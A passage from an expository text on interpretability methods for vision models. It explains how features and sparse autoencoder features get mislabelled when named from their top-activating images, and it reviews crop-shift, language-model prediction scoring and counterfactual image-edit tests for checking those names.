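The freedom to name a feature after the fact is also a risk. People usually name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most, and a handful of pictures nearly always has something in common. Suppose a feature responds to wire mesh, and nine out of ten pictures with prominent mesh show an animal in a cage. There would be about a 35% chance that the ten pictures that activate the feature most all show animals, and "animal" would then seem the obvious name.

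Mahner and colleagues found a real case much like this in VGG-16. One of its dimensions appeared to represent animals and corresponded closely to a human dimension. But it also had high values for cages, mesh and some natural objects, and very low values for some animals. They had already checked the network's dimensions in general by highlighting the important parts of images, generating new images that maximised a dimension, and changing colours, shapes and backgrounds. These checks mostly supported the names. They found the discrepancy only when they looked for images on which people and the network disagreed.

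A name can also fit every picture without showing what the feature responds to. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, note that a feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to the texture of fur. They shifted the crop of each image slightly and measured whether a feature stayed active on the same parts of the picture. Some CLIP features did, which suggests that they respond to local detail. Others became active on different parts, which suggests that they depend on the wider scene.

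One way to check a feature's name is to use it to predict how active the feature will be on new pictures. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated this with language models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. One model takes captions of image patches from five pictures that strongly activate the feature and generates a description of what the feature responds to. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on patches from five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

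Chiaburu and colleagues validated the score in a user study and found that the established measures of SAE interpretability did not correlate with it or with one another. But the new score can only reflect what the captions mention, and random pictures are easy to rule out, as they were in the experiment with ten examples. A feature for mesh might therefore still be mistaken for a feature for animals.

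Changing one thing in a picture is a stricter test. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as whether a belly is plain or striped, or whether an umbrella is present. They then checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched on or off as expected. The same test could be run on the dark-shape feature by replacing the bird with a kite and, separately, the sky with grass. If the name is right, the feature should stay active for the kite and switch off for the grass.

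These edits showed that some features matched an attribute on ordinary photographs without responding to the attribute itself. For one type of SAE trained on the bird pictures, the match with annotated attributes kept improving as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs had more features that just happened to be active on the right photographs.
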